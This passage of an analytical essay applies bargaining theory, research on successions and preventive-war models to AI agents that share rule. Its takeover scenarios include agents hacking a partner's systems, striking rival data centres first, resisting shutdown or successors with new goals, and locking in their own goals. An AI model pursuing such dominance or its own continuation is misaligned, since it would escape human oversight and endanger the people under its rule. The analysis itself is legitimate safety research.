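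Slavery was also the issue that nearly destroyed the constitution. Weingast's *American Civil War Project* (2002), an unfinished book manuscript, argues that the written protections were not enough to reassure slaveholders, who also relied on an informal rule that free and slave states be equal in number. Equal numbers gave each side half the Senate and therefore a veto over national laws. The numbers first balanced in 1796, at eight states each, and Congress then admitted new states in pairs until 1850.

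Applying the balance rule to each new territory caused repeated crises as the country expanded, though compromises in 1820 and 1850 preserved the rule. In the 1850s mass immigration made the North grow faster, slavery was no longer profitable in the West, and an attempt to add Kansas as a slave state failed. Abraham Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it already existed, but he could not bind the next president. In Weingast's summary, slaveholders heard that they were losing their credible commitment and were being asked to rely on trust instead.

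AI co-rulers could face the same difficulty. An agreement that limits what each can lose today may not protect them much if the most valuable resources become available later and they haven't agreed how to divide them.

In the American case, such limits protected slaveholders because slaveholders could break up the country. Enslaved people had no comparable power, and they suffered under the arrangement that kept the country stable. A limit on stakes that kept the peace between AI agents could similarly fail to protect the humans who lived under those agents.

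In *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, Rodriguez and Weingast (2025) argue that all successful constitutions limit the stakes of power, and that giving majorities more control raises those stakes. This is a reason to keep some matters out of reach of a majority vote when three or more AI agents share control. An agent might accept being outvoted on how to spend a common fund, but not on whether the others may switch it off.

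The claim about all successful constitutions is hard to test, because almost every constitution contains some limits and it is easy to decide afterwards that the ones that survived had the right kind. Much of the detailed evidence also comes from one country. The narrower claim that people resist an outcome more when they could lose everything is much easier to accept.

### An even chance of everything

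Contrary to the discussion so far, high stakes look better than low ones in an example from Forethought's paper on agreements made before an intelligence explosion. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. If they make no deal, one of them will gain a decisive advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1, and each is equally likely to win. If they make a deal, each gets 5,000 units.

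Whether the deal is better depends on what extra resources are worth to a party that already has plenty. Forethought assumes logarithmic utility, which means that every tenfold increase is worth the same. Going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0, so the gamble is worth

½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2,

which is the value of having 100 units for certain. The deal offers fifty times as much.

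With linear utility, every unit is worth the same however many a party already has. The gamble is then worth

½ × 10,000 + ½ × 1 = 5,000.5 units.

That is half a unit more than the deal. The difference comes from the example's rounding, because the contest's two outcomes add up to 10,001 units while the deal divides 10,000. The two options are effectively equal, and only the damage from fighting can make the deal better. If the contest destroyed 1 per cent of what the winner gained, the gamble would be worth 4,950.5 units, and the deal would be better by about 1 per cent.

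Diminishing returns also leave far more room for mistakes about the odds of winning. With logarithmic utility, an even split satisfies both sides even if each thinks it has a 92 per cent chance of winning. With linear utility and a 1 per cent loss from fighting, the split fails if each puts its own chance above 50.5 per cent. Goldstein's worry that rivals will disagree about the odds therefore matters much more for parties with linear utility.

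The temptation to cheat differs in the same way. Suppose a co-ruler has 5,000 units and could gamble them on taking everything, with 1 unit left if it fails. It would want at least a 92 per cent chance of success if its utility were logarithmic, but would accept any chance above 50 per cent if its utility were linear and it ignored the damage from fighting.

For small prizes, diminishing returns make little difference. If a party had a million units that it would keep either way, an even chance of winning 10,000 more would be worth 4,988 units to it, almost as much as a certain 5,000. France is in roughly this position with Pheasant Island, where the damage a war would do keeps the peace, rather than diminishing returns.

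Forethought also uses the example to argue for settling early. At even odds, each side needs only 100 units to prefer a deal to the gamble, which leaves 9,800 of the 10,000 to bargain over. If one side becomes 90 per cent likely to win, about 6,000 are left. At 99 per cent, about 880 are left, and the stronger side will insist on roughly 91 per cent of the total. News that moves the odds from 50 per cent to 10 or 90 therefore shrinks the gain from a deal, whichever side it favours. For parties with linear utility, however, the two minimum demands add up to 10,001 units at any odds, so they lose nothing by waiting to see who gets ahead.

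### Agents that always want more

Very large stakes therefore favour sharing among agents with diminishing returns, but make it harder among agents whose returns don't diminish. Suppose each side loses 50 units by fighting, regardless of the size of the prize. That is half of a prize of 100 units, but only 0.5% of a prize of 10,000. This loss matters less as the prize grows, and agents with linear utility have no other reason to prefer a guaranteed share.

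Most people get diminishing returns from their own consumption. It is less clear that states do, although fear of being eliminated probably makes most leaders cautious about gambling everything. An AI agent could instead have linear utility, as Thompson's imaginary paperclip-seeking ASI would if it valued the millionth paperclip as much as the first. An agent with admirable aims might too. Forethought notes that people with impartial values may care about resources more linearly, because twice the resources could help twice as many people.

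Some goals would be worse still. Suppose an agent wants to complete a project that needs 6,000 units and has no use for a smaller amount. Half of 10,000 is worthless to it, so it would rather take an even chance of getting everything. Two such agents could hold a lottery instead of fighting, but the loser would have to hand over everything to a rival it could no longer resist.

Rivals with different attitudes to risk can still make a deal. At even odds, an agent with logarithmic utility would accept anything above 100 units, while one with linear utility would insist on about 5,001. Any split that gives the linear agent between 5,001 and 9,900 units satisfies both. The agent more willing to gamble has the stronger bargaining position, so it may well get most of the prize.

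Such rivals can also insure each other when nobody knows how large the prize will be. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie has linear utility and Bob has logarithmic utility. Each has an even chance of receiving 100 units if resources are plentiful or 10 if they are not. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units in the good case, and Annie agrees to pay Bob 8 in the bad one. Annie's expected total rises from 55 units to 66. Bob's original prospects were worth as much to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and his new ones are worth as much as a guaranteed 35.5. Two AI agents could make a similar deal that gives the cautious one a higher minimum and the bolder one more of any growth.

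If developers could choose an AI agent's attitude to risk, they could make it a safer co-ruler by having it value each additional gain much less than the last. This would help only if the attitude survived further training and the agent's own changes to itself. The agent's partners would also need a way to confirm it, since an agent seeking a good deal would have reason to exaggerate its willingness to gamble.

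### Resources that nobody owns yet

Past co-rulers mostly shared existing things whose value changed slowly. The largest resources that AI agents might divide are in space, and nobody can use most of them yet. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as people now use, and our galaxy contains at least 100 billion other stars. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming sovereignty over any of this but does not clearly settle who owns what a company extracts.

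Fast growth could bring part of this within reach in decades. Energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's whole output. That would take more than 1,500 years at 2 per cent growth a year, but only about 44 years if AI systems and automated factories could double energy use every year. Although physical limits might well prevent such growth from lasting, co-rulers would have to consider the possibility when they wrote their terms.

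A resource can also go from worthless to valuable when somebody creates a right to own it. Nobody could legally own part of the radio spectrum in the early twentieth century, and people treated the first serious proposal to auction it as a joke. Forethought recounts that the first American auction raised more than $600 million and later ones raised tens of billions. If governments one day auctioned stars in the same way, a party with twice the wealth could buy twice as many, so a temporary lead on Earth might become a much longer-lasting one in space.

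People may also misjudge what their claims are worth. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, which left a small number of insiders extremely rich. Forethought suggests that society could limit the share of future resources that people may stake in early deals, perhaps to 10 per cent. AI co-rulers could adopt a similar limit, so that a bad early agreement would lose them only part of their future resources. They could also leave distant resources out of the agreement for now, or set a date to review the terms.

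### Whether abundance would lower the stakes

Optimists might reply that growth on this scale would give rivals much less reason to fight. One per cent of the resources in Forethought's example is 100 units, ten times what each country has today. A rival sure of becoming ten times richer might not care much that another became even richer.

The best evidence for this reply comes from democracies. The political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues found that between 1950 and 1990, no democracy fell in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. Przeworski argues that people in rich countries have too much to lose by turning against democracy, because some extra income means little to them compared with the danger of a struggle for power and of life under a dictator.

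There have been exceptions since, usually illustrated by Thailand, where the army overthrew elected governments in 2006 and 2014. In Hungary and Turkey, elected leaders have weakened courts and the press without a coup, which a count of fallen democracies can easily omit. The link between income and democratic survival is still strong, but income may not be the main cause, because rich countries also differ from poor ones in many other ways, including education and the strength of their institutions.

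Diminishing returns alone do not guarantee that abundance will make rivals less willing to fight. A party with logarithmic utility cares only about the ratios between amounts. If every amount in Forethought's example were a thousand times larger, the deal would still be worth fifty times the gamble to that party, and it would still break an even split if it had a 93 per cent chance of winning. Abundance does remove the reason to fight when wants have a limit. If neither agent has any use for more than 4,000 units, for example, an even split of 10,000 gives both everything they want.

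Abundance also does not end competition for power. An agent with a million times today's resources would still be in danger from a rival with a billion times as much. Each might want more data centres or weapons simply because the other had them, however rich both became.

Co-rulers could try to use abundance more deliberately by guaranteeing everyone a generous minimum. In Forethought's example, suppose the loser of a contest were sure to keep 1,000 units and the winner got the other 9,000. Losing would be much less frightening, so each side would be less likely to attack out of fear. But a party with logarithmic utility would now value the gamble at 3,000 units, up from 100, so starting a fight would also be less reckless. The guarantee would also depend on the winner honouring it when nobody could force it to.

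## What happens when rulers do not die or leave office

A co-ruler with a poor share has more reason to keep the peace if it expects the other side's leader to die or lose office fairly soon. The next leader may be weaker or friendlier, old grudges may fade, and the co-ruler may be able to renegotiate terms that the last leader refused to discuss.

Suppose a rival leader has a 5 per cent chance of leaving in any given year. The chance that the leader will have left is about 64 per cent after 20 years (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 92 per cent after 50. If the rival never dies and nobody can remove it, the chance is zero however long one waits.

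A change of leader helps a waiting rival only if the other side's goals or strength also change. Frederick the Great of Prussia was close to defeat in the Seven Years' War when Empress Elizabeth of Russia died in January 1762. Her successor, Peter III, admired Frederick, made peace within months and gave back the land Russia had taken. Hitler hoped for a similar rescue when Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945, but Harry Truman kept Roosevelt's war aims, and Germany surrendered less than four weeks later.

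### When a grudge ends with a leader

A change of leader can let two states start cooperating again without either having to forgive the other. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* models this as punishment aimed at individual leaders. If a leader cheats on an agreement, other states refuse to cooperate until that leader leaves office. Citizens then have a reason to remove the leader, if doing so is easy enough, and cooperation can resume under a successor.

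If an AI agent cheated and could not be replaced, nobody could end the punishment this way. Its partners would have to choose between dealing with an agent that had cheated them and never dealing with it again.

*Peace through Insecurity*, which covers leaders from 1919 to 1992, found that those at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. That risk seems to make leaders more careful, and a ruler that nobody could remove would lack this restraint.

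Political scientists disagree about how much has to change before a long rivalry ends. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* finds that a rivalry is far more likely to end when leaders rely on a different group of supporters to stay in office. *A certain gamble* (2023) argues that only a change in a rival's governing institutions should end a rivalry. A new leader's friendlier policies might last only as long as that leader stays in office.

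### What leaders' deaths have changed

Leaders often lose office because a war or the economy is going badly, so it is hard to tell what a change of leader causes. To avoid this problem, Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter*, studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of these deaths was close to random. Jones and Olken compared economic growth in the five years before and after each one.

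Growth changed more than chance would explain. A leader one standard deviation better than another raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The study found a strong effect in autocracies and detected none in democracies. China's economy, for example, grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent after him. However, *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found that few individual leaders had a statistically clear effect on growth, so it is hard to tell which deaths mattered.

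The evidence on war is weaker. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in conflict after the deaths, but wars are rare enough that a sample of 57 deaths could easily be too small to show a real effect. Individual cases are mixed. Mozambique's president Samora Machel died in a plane crash in 1986, and his successor eventually made peace with the country's insurgents. Ayatollah Khomeini is said to have blocked peace talks between Iran and Iraq for years by treating the war as a religious cause, yet he accepted a ceasefire in 1988, the year before he died.

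Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss*, applied a similar method to assassinations. They found 298 attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Their main comparison uses the 251 attempts in which the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, because luck then largely decides whether the leader lives. In 1939, for example, bad weather forced Hitler to take a train instead of flying, so he left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb meant for him exploded.

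The leader's death had no detectable effect on whether a new war began. When the leader died rather than survived, smaller conflicts already under way were 33 percentage points more likely to intensify, and full-scale wars were 25 points less likely to continue. Neither of these differences is firm, since ones this large would appear by chance 5 to 13 per cent of the time, depending on the test.

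There is better evidence that an autocrat's death can change how a country is governed. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after a successful assassination of an autocrat than after a failed one. The gap was 19 points after ten years but much smaller after twenty. This gives some support to the fear that tyranny would be harder to end if rulers did not die.

Rebel leaders may matter more to war than heads of state do. Tiernay (2015), in *Killing Kony*, found that civil wars were 398 per cent more likely to end (about five times as likely) when the rebel leader was captured or killed, and less likely to end while a group's founder was still in charge. This fits the idea that some leaders keep a war going, though losing a leader can also weaken a group without changing its aims. Governments may also find it easier to catch the leaders of groups they are already defeating.

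### Why a succession can start a war

A ruler's death can also end a peace that depended on that ruler. In *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, Kokkonen and Sundell studied monarchs in 28 states over 800 years. Because unrest can itself bring down a ruler, they used natural deaths to isolate the effect of succession. They found that successions substantially increased the risk of civil war.

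Outsiders could take advantage of a disputed succession. When Pizarro invaded the Inca Empire in 1531, rival brothers were fighting over the throne. Such disputes also set off international wars, including those over the Spanish, Polish and Austrian thrones in the eighteenth century.

Clear rules made successions safer. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherits, so everyone knows in advance whom to support. Kokkonen and Sundell, in *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, report that primogeniture was associated with fewer civil wars at successions, fewer coups and longer reigns in 27 European monarchies between 1000 and 1800. Having an obvious heir was worth more than having the best available ruler, which a king's eldest son seldom was.

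Primogeniture also solved a problem within the ruling elite. If a king has no heir, nobles have little reason to stay loyal, because he cannot reward them after he dies. If he appoints an heir, that person may have the power and motive to overthrow him. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, argue that an eldest son is safer because he is young enough to wait. Their data on 961 monarchs in 42 states show fewer depositions under primogeniture. But an heir has reason to wait only if the king will eventually die.

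A rival may also dislike the likely successor. Wolford (2012), in *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining*, models leaders who can renegotiate agreements they inherit. If the present leader would lose office by making concessions and a more warlike successor is waiting, the rival may offer extra concessions to keep the present leader in power. If the likely successor is softer, the rival may attack to bring the change forward, so the prospect of turnover can cause a war instead of making it unnecessary.

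*Wars of Succession* (Wolford 2018) adds a case in which concessions do not work. A foreign state faces a peaceful leader who will probably lose office to a hawk. Because the hawk could break any agreement, the foreign state attacks while the peaceful leader is still in office, hoping that a decisive victory will secure terms that nobody can renegotiate. New leaders also have reason to bluff about how willing they are to fight. According to *Same as the Old Boss*, the danger depends partly on how they came to power.

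*Changing horses in midstream* finds that a new government leader from inside the existing regime can make a civil war settlement more likely, while other leadership changes may prolong the war. An insider may see the war differently without making the rebels doubt that the government's promises still hold.

Shared sovereignty has survived some successions and broken down over others. In Samoa, the king's death in 1898 led to the fighting that ended joint rule, because the three powers backed different heirs. Andorra has survived dozens of successions on each side. This was probably easier because each new bishop or French ruler took over an existing office, and the other co-ruler normally had little say in who filled it.

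If co-rulers never died, neither would have to worry that a stranger might inherit the other's promises, and outsiders would have fewer moments of weakness to exploit. But a co-ruler with bad terms could no longer hope for a better partner.

### Long horizons can encourage war

A ruler who never dies also has a longer future to consider. As in the repeated game, this makes punishment for cheating matter more, but it raises the value of a victory that ends the rivalry for good.

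The second effect is strongest when peace is expensive to maintain. *When Prospective Leader Turnover Promotes Peace* (Schub 2020) considers states that have to keep spending on weapons to deter a rival. Such a state may prefer to attack and end the expense, but it has a reason to wait if the rival's leader is likely to change. An article on this research (PRI 2021) reports that the annual risk of war is about 2 percentage points lower when a rival's leaders change often.

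Suppose two states share a territory worth 1 a year, taking half each, and each spends 0.05 a year on weapons. A war would cost each side 1. Each is equally likely to win, and the winner would take everything and never need to arm again. If a state has linear utility, only the costs matter to its choice. War is better for it if its arming costs over all future years total more than 1.

With δ again as the weight on next year, arming against a rival that never leaves costs 0.05/(1 − δ) in total. Now let h be the yearly chance that the rival's leader leaves, and suppose that any successor would be friendly enough for both sides to disarm. The total becomes

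0.05/(1 − δ(1 − h)).

| Weight on next year (δ) | Total cost of arming if the rival never leaves | Total cost if the rival has a 5% yearly chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 0.98 | 2.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 5.00 | 0.84 |

A state with a discount factor (δ) of 0.98 would attack the undying rival but wait for the mortal one to die or leave office. Greater patience makes war with the undying rival more attractive because a patient state gives more weight to future spending, and without war it would be paying for weapons forever.

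The result depends on what successors are like. If only half of them were friendly, arming would cost 1.12 in total at a δ of 0.98, and the state would fight. Schub's own argument depends less on friendly successors. According to PoliSciData's summary, waiting can make sense even if a new leader might make peace more costly, because the change would affect the two sides differently.

Two laboratory experiments support the idea that a longer future can make conflict more likely. In Dustin Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), people divided a resource for real money while their bargaining strength changed. Outcomes were more wasteful when further rounds were more likely. This is the commitment problem again, since a side that expects to grow weaker has more to lose if the game lasts a long time.

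Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas tested a different reason to fight in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (2014). Their players could settle or fight. A settlement covered only the current round, but winning a fight brought an advantage that carried over into later rounds. Players fought more often when the game was more likely to continue.

Other experiments have found that people usually cooperate more when they expect to meet again. These two games had different results because they included a shift in strength or a lasting reward for winning. People playing for small sums also differ greatly from rulers deciding on war, so the experiments are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. For AI agents, a long horizon would help if keeping the peace took few resources and no single fight could be final, but it would do harm if peace meant a permanent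 arms race that one victory could end.

### AI systems that are replaced but keep their goals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), list ageing and death among the reasons past governments have not lasted. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg estimating that the average dictator would stay in power only 4 years longer if nobody aged.

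Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but most leaders leave office in other ways. In Jones and Olken's data on nearly 1,200 departures between 1945 and 2000, 105 leaders died in office, 65 of them from natural causes. Opponents deposed another 222, and 310 lost elections. A human ruler who stopped ageing would still face coups and voters, so a rival could reasonably hope for a change of ruler.

An AI agent might escape the threats that remove human rulers. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that advanced AI systems would not age, and that storing copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassins. AI systems could also do the work of soldiers and officials, whose support human rulers need and sometimes lose. If such an agent also had far more power than anyone who might rebel, its yearly chance of losing office could be close to zero.

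Developers usually replace their leading AI models within months, much faster than most countries change their leaders, so today's models are unlike rulers who never die or leave office. If each new model counted as a new ruler, a rival disadvantaged under one ruler would seldom wait long for the next.

But replacing a model need not change the goals it serves. A company that retires one model and releases another probably wants the same things as before. European monarchies similarly distinguished the king from the crown. The historian Ernst Kantorowicz described the idea that a king had two bodies, a natural one that died and a political one that did not. The crown's claims and debts belonged to the political body, so they could pass to the next king.

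| What happens to the AI agent | Do its goals change? | What a rival might gain by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| One copy fails and another takes over | No | Nothing |
| A newer model replaces it and serves the same goals | No | Very little, and the newer model may be stronger |
| Further training changes what it pursues | Yes | A friendlier partner, or a more hostile one |
| Someone else takes control of it | Perhaps, if the new controller wants something different | A chance to renegotiate, as with a new human leader |

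The second row is most like Truman replacing Roosevelt. A co-ruler that treated each new model as a fresh start could repeat Hitler's mistake. The change in the third row is easy to miss because the agent might keep its name, hardware and most of its abilities while becoming a different partner.

An autonomous AI agent that could choose its own successor would have good reason to pick one with the same goals. Kings could only hope that their sons would agree with them, whereas an AI agent might be able to copy its goals exactly. *AGI and Lock-in* also describes ways to stop goals from changing as a system learns, such as frequently resetting it to a version that has passed extensive tests. Replacing an agent, even daily, would then give its rivals no hope of a successor with different goals.

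AI agents may not be able to keep their goals fixed over time. Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system exactly the goals its makers intend, and an AI agent building a more capable successor could face the same problem. The successor might end up with different goals without anyone having planned the change. Learning could also change an agent's goals if, as in humans, they were not separate from its habits and its knowledge of the world. AI agents might therefore still have a kind of turnover, but rivals would find it hard to predict or even notice.

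Fast progress would make waiting less useful even against rulers who do leave. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AI could greatly speed up both technological change and the events that lead to war. If ten years' worth of such events took place in one year, a leader with a 5 per cent yearly chance of leaving would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of leaving during what is now a year's worth of events, so a human president could seem almost permanent to a rival AI agent.

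Co-rulers could create turnover by giving each agent a fixed term and replacing it with one whose goals were partly new. The history of monarchy suggests that they should choose each successor well in advance, and that a predictable choice may be safer than the best one. Whether an outgoing agent could bind its successor to its promises is a separate problem. Fixed terms would also shorten each agent's horizon, so an agent near the end of its term would have less reason to fear punishment. If it cared about what happened afterward, it might start a war to prevent a successor with different goals from taking over.

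## Sudden shifts in power and the advantage of striking first

A co-ruler that expects to become much weaker may prefer to fight now, even though a war would leave both sides worse off than a lasting deal. In 1914 German leaders worried about the rapid growth of Russia's military power. Fearon argues that a declining power fears the peace it will have to accept later more than an attack. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without going to war, which threatened the stability of Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody would have expected it to keep the promise.

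Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself. The historian A. J. P. Taylor went further, arguing that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, one that a state starts to stop a rival from growing stronger.

### Why a declining side attacks

Suppose A and B share something that yields 1 this year and 1 next year. A war would settle who gets both years' yield and would cost each side 0.1. B would win with a probability of 0.8 today, so fighting now is worth

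0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5

to B. If B keeps the peace, the most it can get this year is 1, and then only if A gives up its whole share. Next year's terms depend on how strong B is by then. Let w be B's chance of winning a war next year. If A can set the terms, it will offer B only what B could get by fighting, which is w − 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + w − 0.1 to B, and B will attack now unless w is at least 0.6.

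If B expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.5, peace is worth at most 1.4 to B, but attacking now is worth 1.5, so B attacks. Both sides would do better with a split that gave B 0.8 each year, since B would get 1.6 instead of 1.5 and A would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. But B knows that A would cut B's share to 0.4 next year, so the commitment problem rules out the deal.

Making war more destructive would not help in this version of the example. Greater destruction makes fighting now less attractive to B, but it also lets A reduce its offer to B next year by the same amount.

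In *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), the declining side makes the offers instead. B then has to leave A only what A could get by fighting, so B keeps w + 0.1 next year and accepts peace if w is at least 0.4. A fall from 0.8 to 0.5 would no longer lead to war. Co-rulers could make their agreement safer by deciding in advance that whichever side has become weaker proposes any new terms, although a much stronger partner might ignore the rule.

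In Powell's fuller model the rivalry continues indefinitely, and a war destroys a fraction d of the prize. If both sides are patient, the declining side attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than

d/(1 − d).

The shift in power needed to cause war is about 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and 25 points if it would destroy a fifth. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough. Here the destructiveness of war does help prevent it, so smaller shifts could cause war among AI agents if digital wars destroyed less than conventional ones.

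Monteiro and Debs (2018) argue in *An Economic Theory of War* that rising states start wars too, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. Fearon's and Powell's models predict that a rising state will wait, so they can't fully explain why wars start.

A rising state can also avoid the problem by giving up some of its future strength. Fearon points to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that shifts in power never lead to war when both sides know all the relevant facts and can bargain over the sources of their power. Its examples include demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes. In the two-year example, A could agree to stop growing once B's chance of winning had fallen to 0.6. AI agents might do the same by capping their computing capacity or handing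 some of it over.

A cap on hardware might not be enough, because an agent could become stronger without acquiring anything new. In Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* (2026), James Tillman argues that some AI models now keep improving when they spend far more computing power on a task than they ever used per task in training. Such an agent could use most of its data centres for a month on a single problem, such as designing better learning algorithms or finding a way into its partner's systems.

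### When whoever strikes first is likely to win

Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Neither can trust the other to keep the peace, and repeated interaction does not help, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate.

Suppose A and B share a prize worth 1. Whoever strikes first wins with a probability of 0.7, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.15. Each can therefore expect 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 from a surprise attack and will accept peace only if it gets at least that much. These minimums add up to 1.1, so no split can satisfy both. Yet both would do better with an equal split, which gives each 0.5, than if they attacked at the same moment, which gives each 0.35.

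In general, no split will hold if striking first, rather than being attacked, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. Here it raises the chance by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the combined losses are 0.3. If striking first won only 60 per cent of the time, each side would need at least 45 per cent, so any split between 45–55 and 55–45 would hold.

Powell treats a first-strike advantage as a kind of sudden shift in power. A side that decides to talk passes the chance to strike first to its rival, so its position worsens at once. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize, no split can hold when the first-strike advantage exceeds d/(1 − d). The same limit applies to shifts in power and, in Goldstein's model, to disagreement about the odds. All three use up the same margin, so they add together. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the margin is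 25 percentage points. Patient rivals could then keep the peace despite ten points of disagreement, a ten-point first-strike advantage or a ten-point decline, but not all three at once.

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been large enough to cause war by itself. Europe's leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had already lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages leave fewer workable deals, which makes other problems harder to solve.

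The advantage of striking first also gives rivals a reason to keep secrets. Before their war of 1904, Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake without revealing how it planned to win. An AI agent that had found a way into its partner's systems would face the same problem, because proving it would let the partner fix the weakness.

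### Whether AI favours attack or defence

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that when attacking is easier, even states that only want to be safe end up threatening each other. The danger is greatest when nobody can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. Computing capacity has this problem, since an agent can use the same data centre to repair its own software or to search for flaws in its partner's.

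According to Fearon, the gunslingers' problem arises only if attacking improves a side's odds of winning. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, fewer splits will satisfy both sides, but some still will. New weapons that make total victory and total defeat both more likely could even discourage war, because they make war riskier for a side that mainly wants to survive.

In cyber operations, the balance between attack and defense may depend on how much each side invests. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, takes this idea from 2019 work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so the defender has to find nearly all of them.

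| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Chance that the attacker finds one the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When both sides search harder for software flaws, the attacker benefits at first, and the defender benefits only once the search is almost complete. Very capable AI agents might eventually make their systems safe this way, but they could go through a dangerous period first. Every new piece of software would also bring new flaws.

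Data centres look easier to strike than to defend, because a large one is hard to hide, cannot move and depends on outside electricity. But a surprise attack is tempting only if it leaves the victim unable to respond. If an agent's hardware were spread over 10 sites and each strike had a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of destroying them all would be 35 per cent. With 50 sites, it would be about 0.5 per cent. Spreading out the hardware would probably make it less efficient, but co-rulers might accept that to reduce the temptation to strike.

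Space launch may favour whoever gets ahead early. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They consider whether the United States could use this lead to shut rivals out of space, and whether dominance there could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

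An early lead in space could also grow, because the leader would get the scarce orbital slots, have more chances to improve its technology, and be able to use material that nobody had to launch from Earth. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. A rival that expected to lose access to space would have the most reason to strike the launch sites early, before the leader had much in orbit. This is the declining side's problem again, and it would be just as serious for two AI agents if one controlled most of the rockets.

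Any view about conflict between star systems rests on physics and guesswork. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need more than 40 years to reach the nearest star. A defender already there would have decades to build and disperse, which suggests settled systems would be hard to conquer. But a one-kilogram object at that speed carries about as much energy as 100,000 tonnes of TNT, and the defender might get little warning.

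The greatest advantage probably goes to whoever reaches a star system first, because an empty system has no defender, so a co-ruler would gain by setting out before its partner. Distance would also slow retaliation. News of a breach near the closest star would take more than four years to reach Earth, and a ship sent in response would take another four decades to arrive.

### Deterring a bid for dominance

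Sudden shifts in power often come from a party's decision, such as the decision to train a much more capable AI system. A rival could try to deter that decision by threatening to wreck the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would respond with sabotage, which could range from covert interference with training to strikes on data centres. Rivals would have reason to act even if they expected the state to lose control of its AI, because that would endanger them too.

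According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation of the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They want states to keep it stable by making clear in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see what happens inside them. They also warn that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, for example by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers or making missile defence work, which could give a state a decisive advantage.

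Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would be reliable enough to deter a bid for dominance. Suppose, for example, that shared control is worth 5 to a state, a successful bid is worth 10, and a sabotaged bid is worth 3. If r is the chance that sabotage works, the expected value of a bid is 10 − 7r, so sabotage deters it only if r is at least about 71 per cent. A rival that detected 80 per cent of bids and stopped 80 per cent of those it detected would stop only 64 per cent overall.

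Critics also worry that a rival might struggle to decide which step in an AI system's gradual improvement justified an attack. It might wait too long to stop the project, or attack too soon and start a war over a project that was never going to bring dominance.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. This arrangement would probably be more dangerous between AI agents than between states, because an attack on the data centre an agent runs on could be fatal to it. MAIM requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, and between two AI agents that vulnerability could give each a reason to strike first. It would be safer if each agent could stop the other from building a more capable successor but could not disable the other altogether.

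### How much of a head start one agent needs

*The Polarity Problem* considers whether several powerful AI agents would exist for long enough to share anything. In its basic model, the first such agent prepares an attack on potential rivals as soon as it can, and the next one to appear prepares a defence. The first agent takes over if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second agent is behind the first. The time that each agent needs to develop makes no difference to the result, provided it is the same for both.

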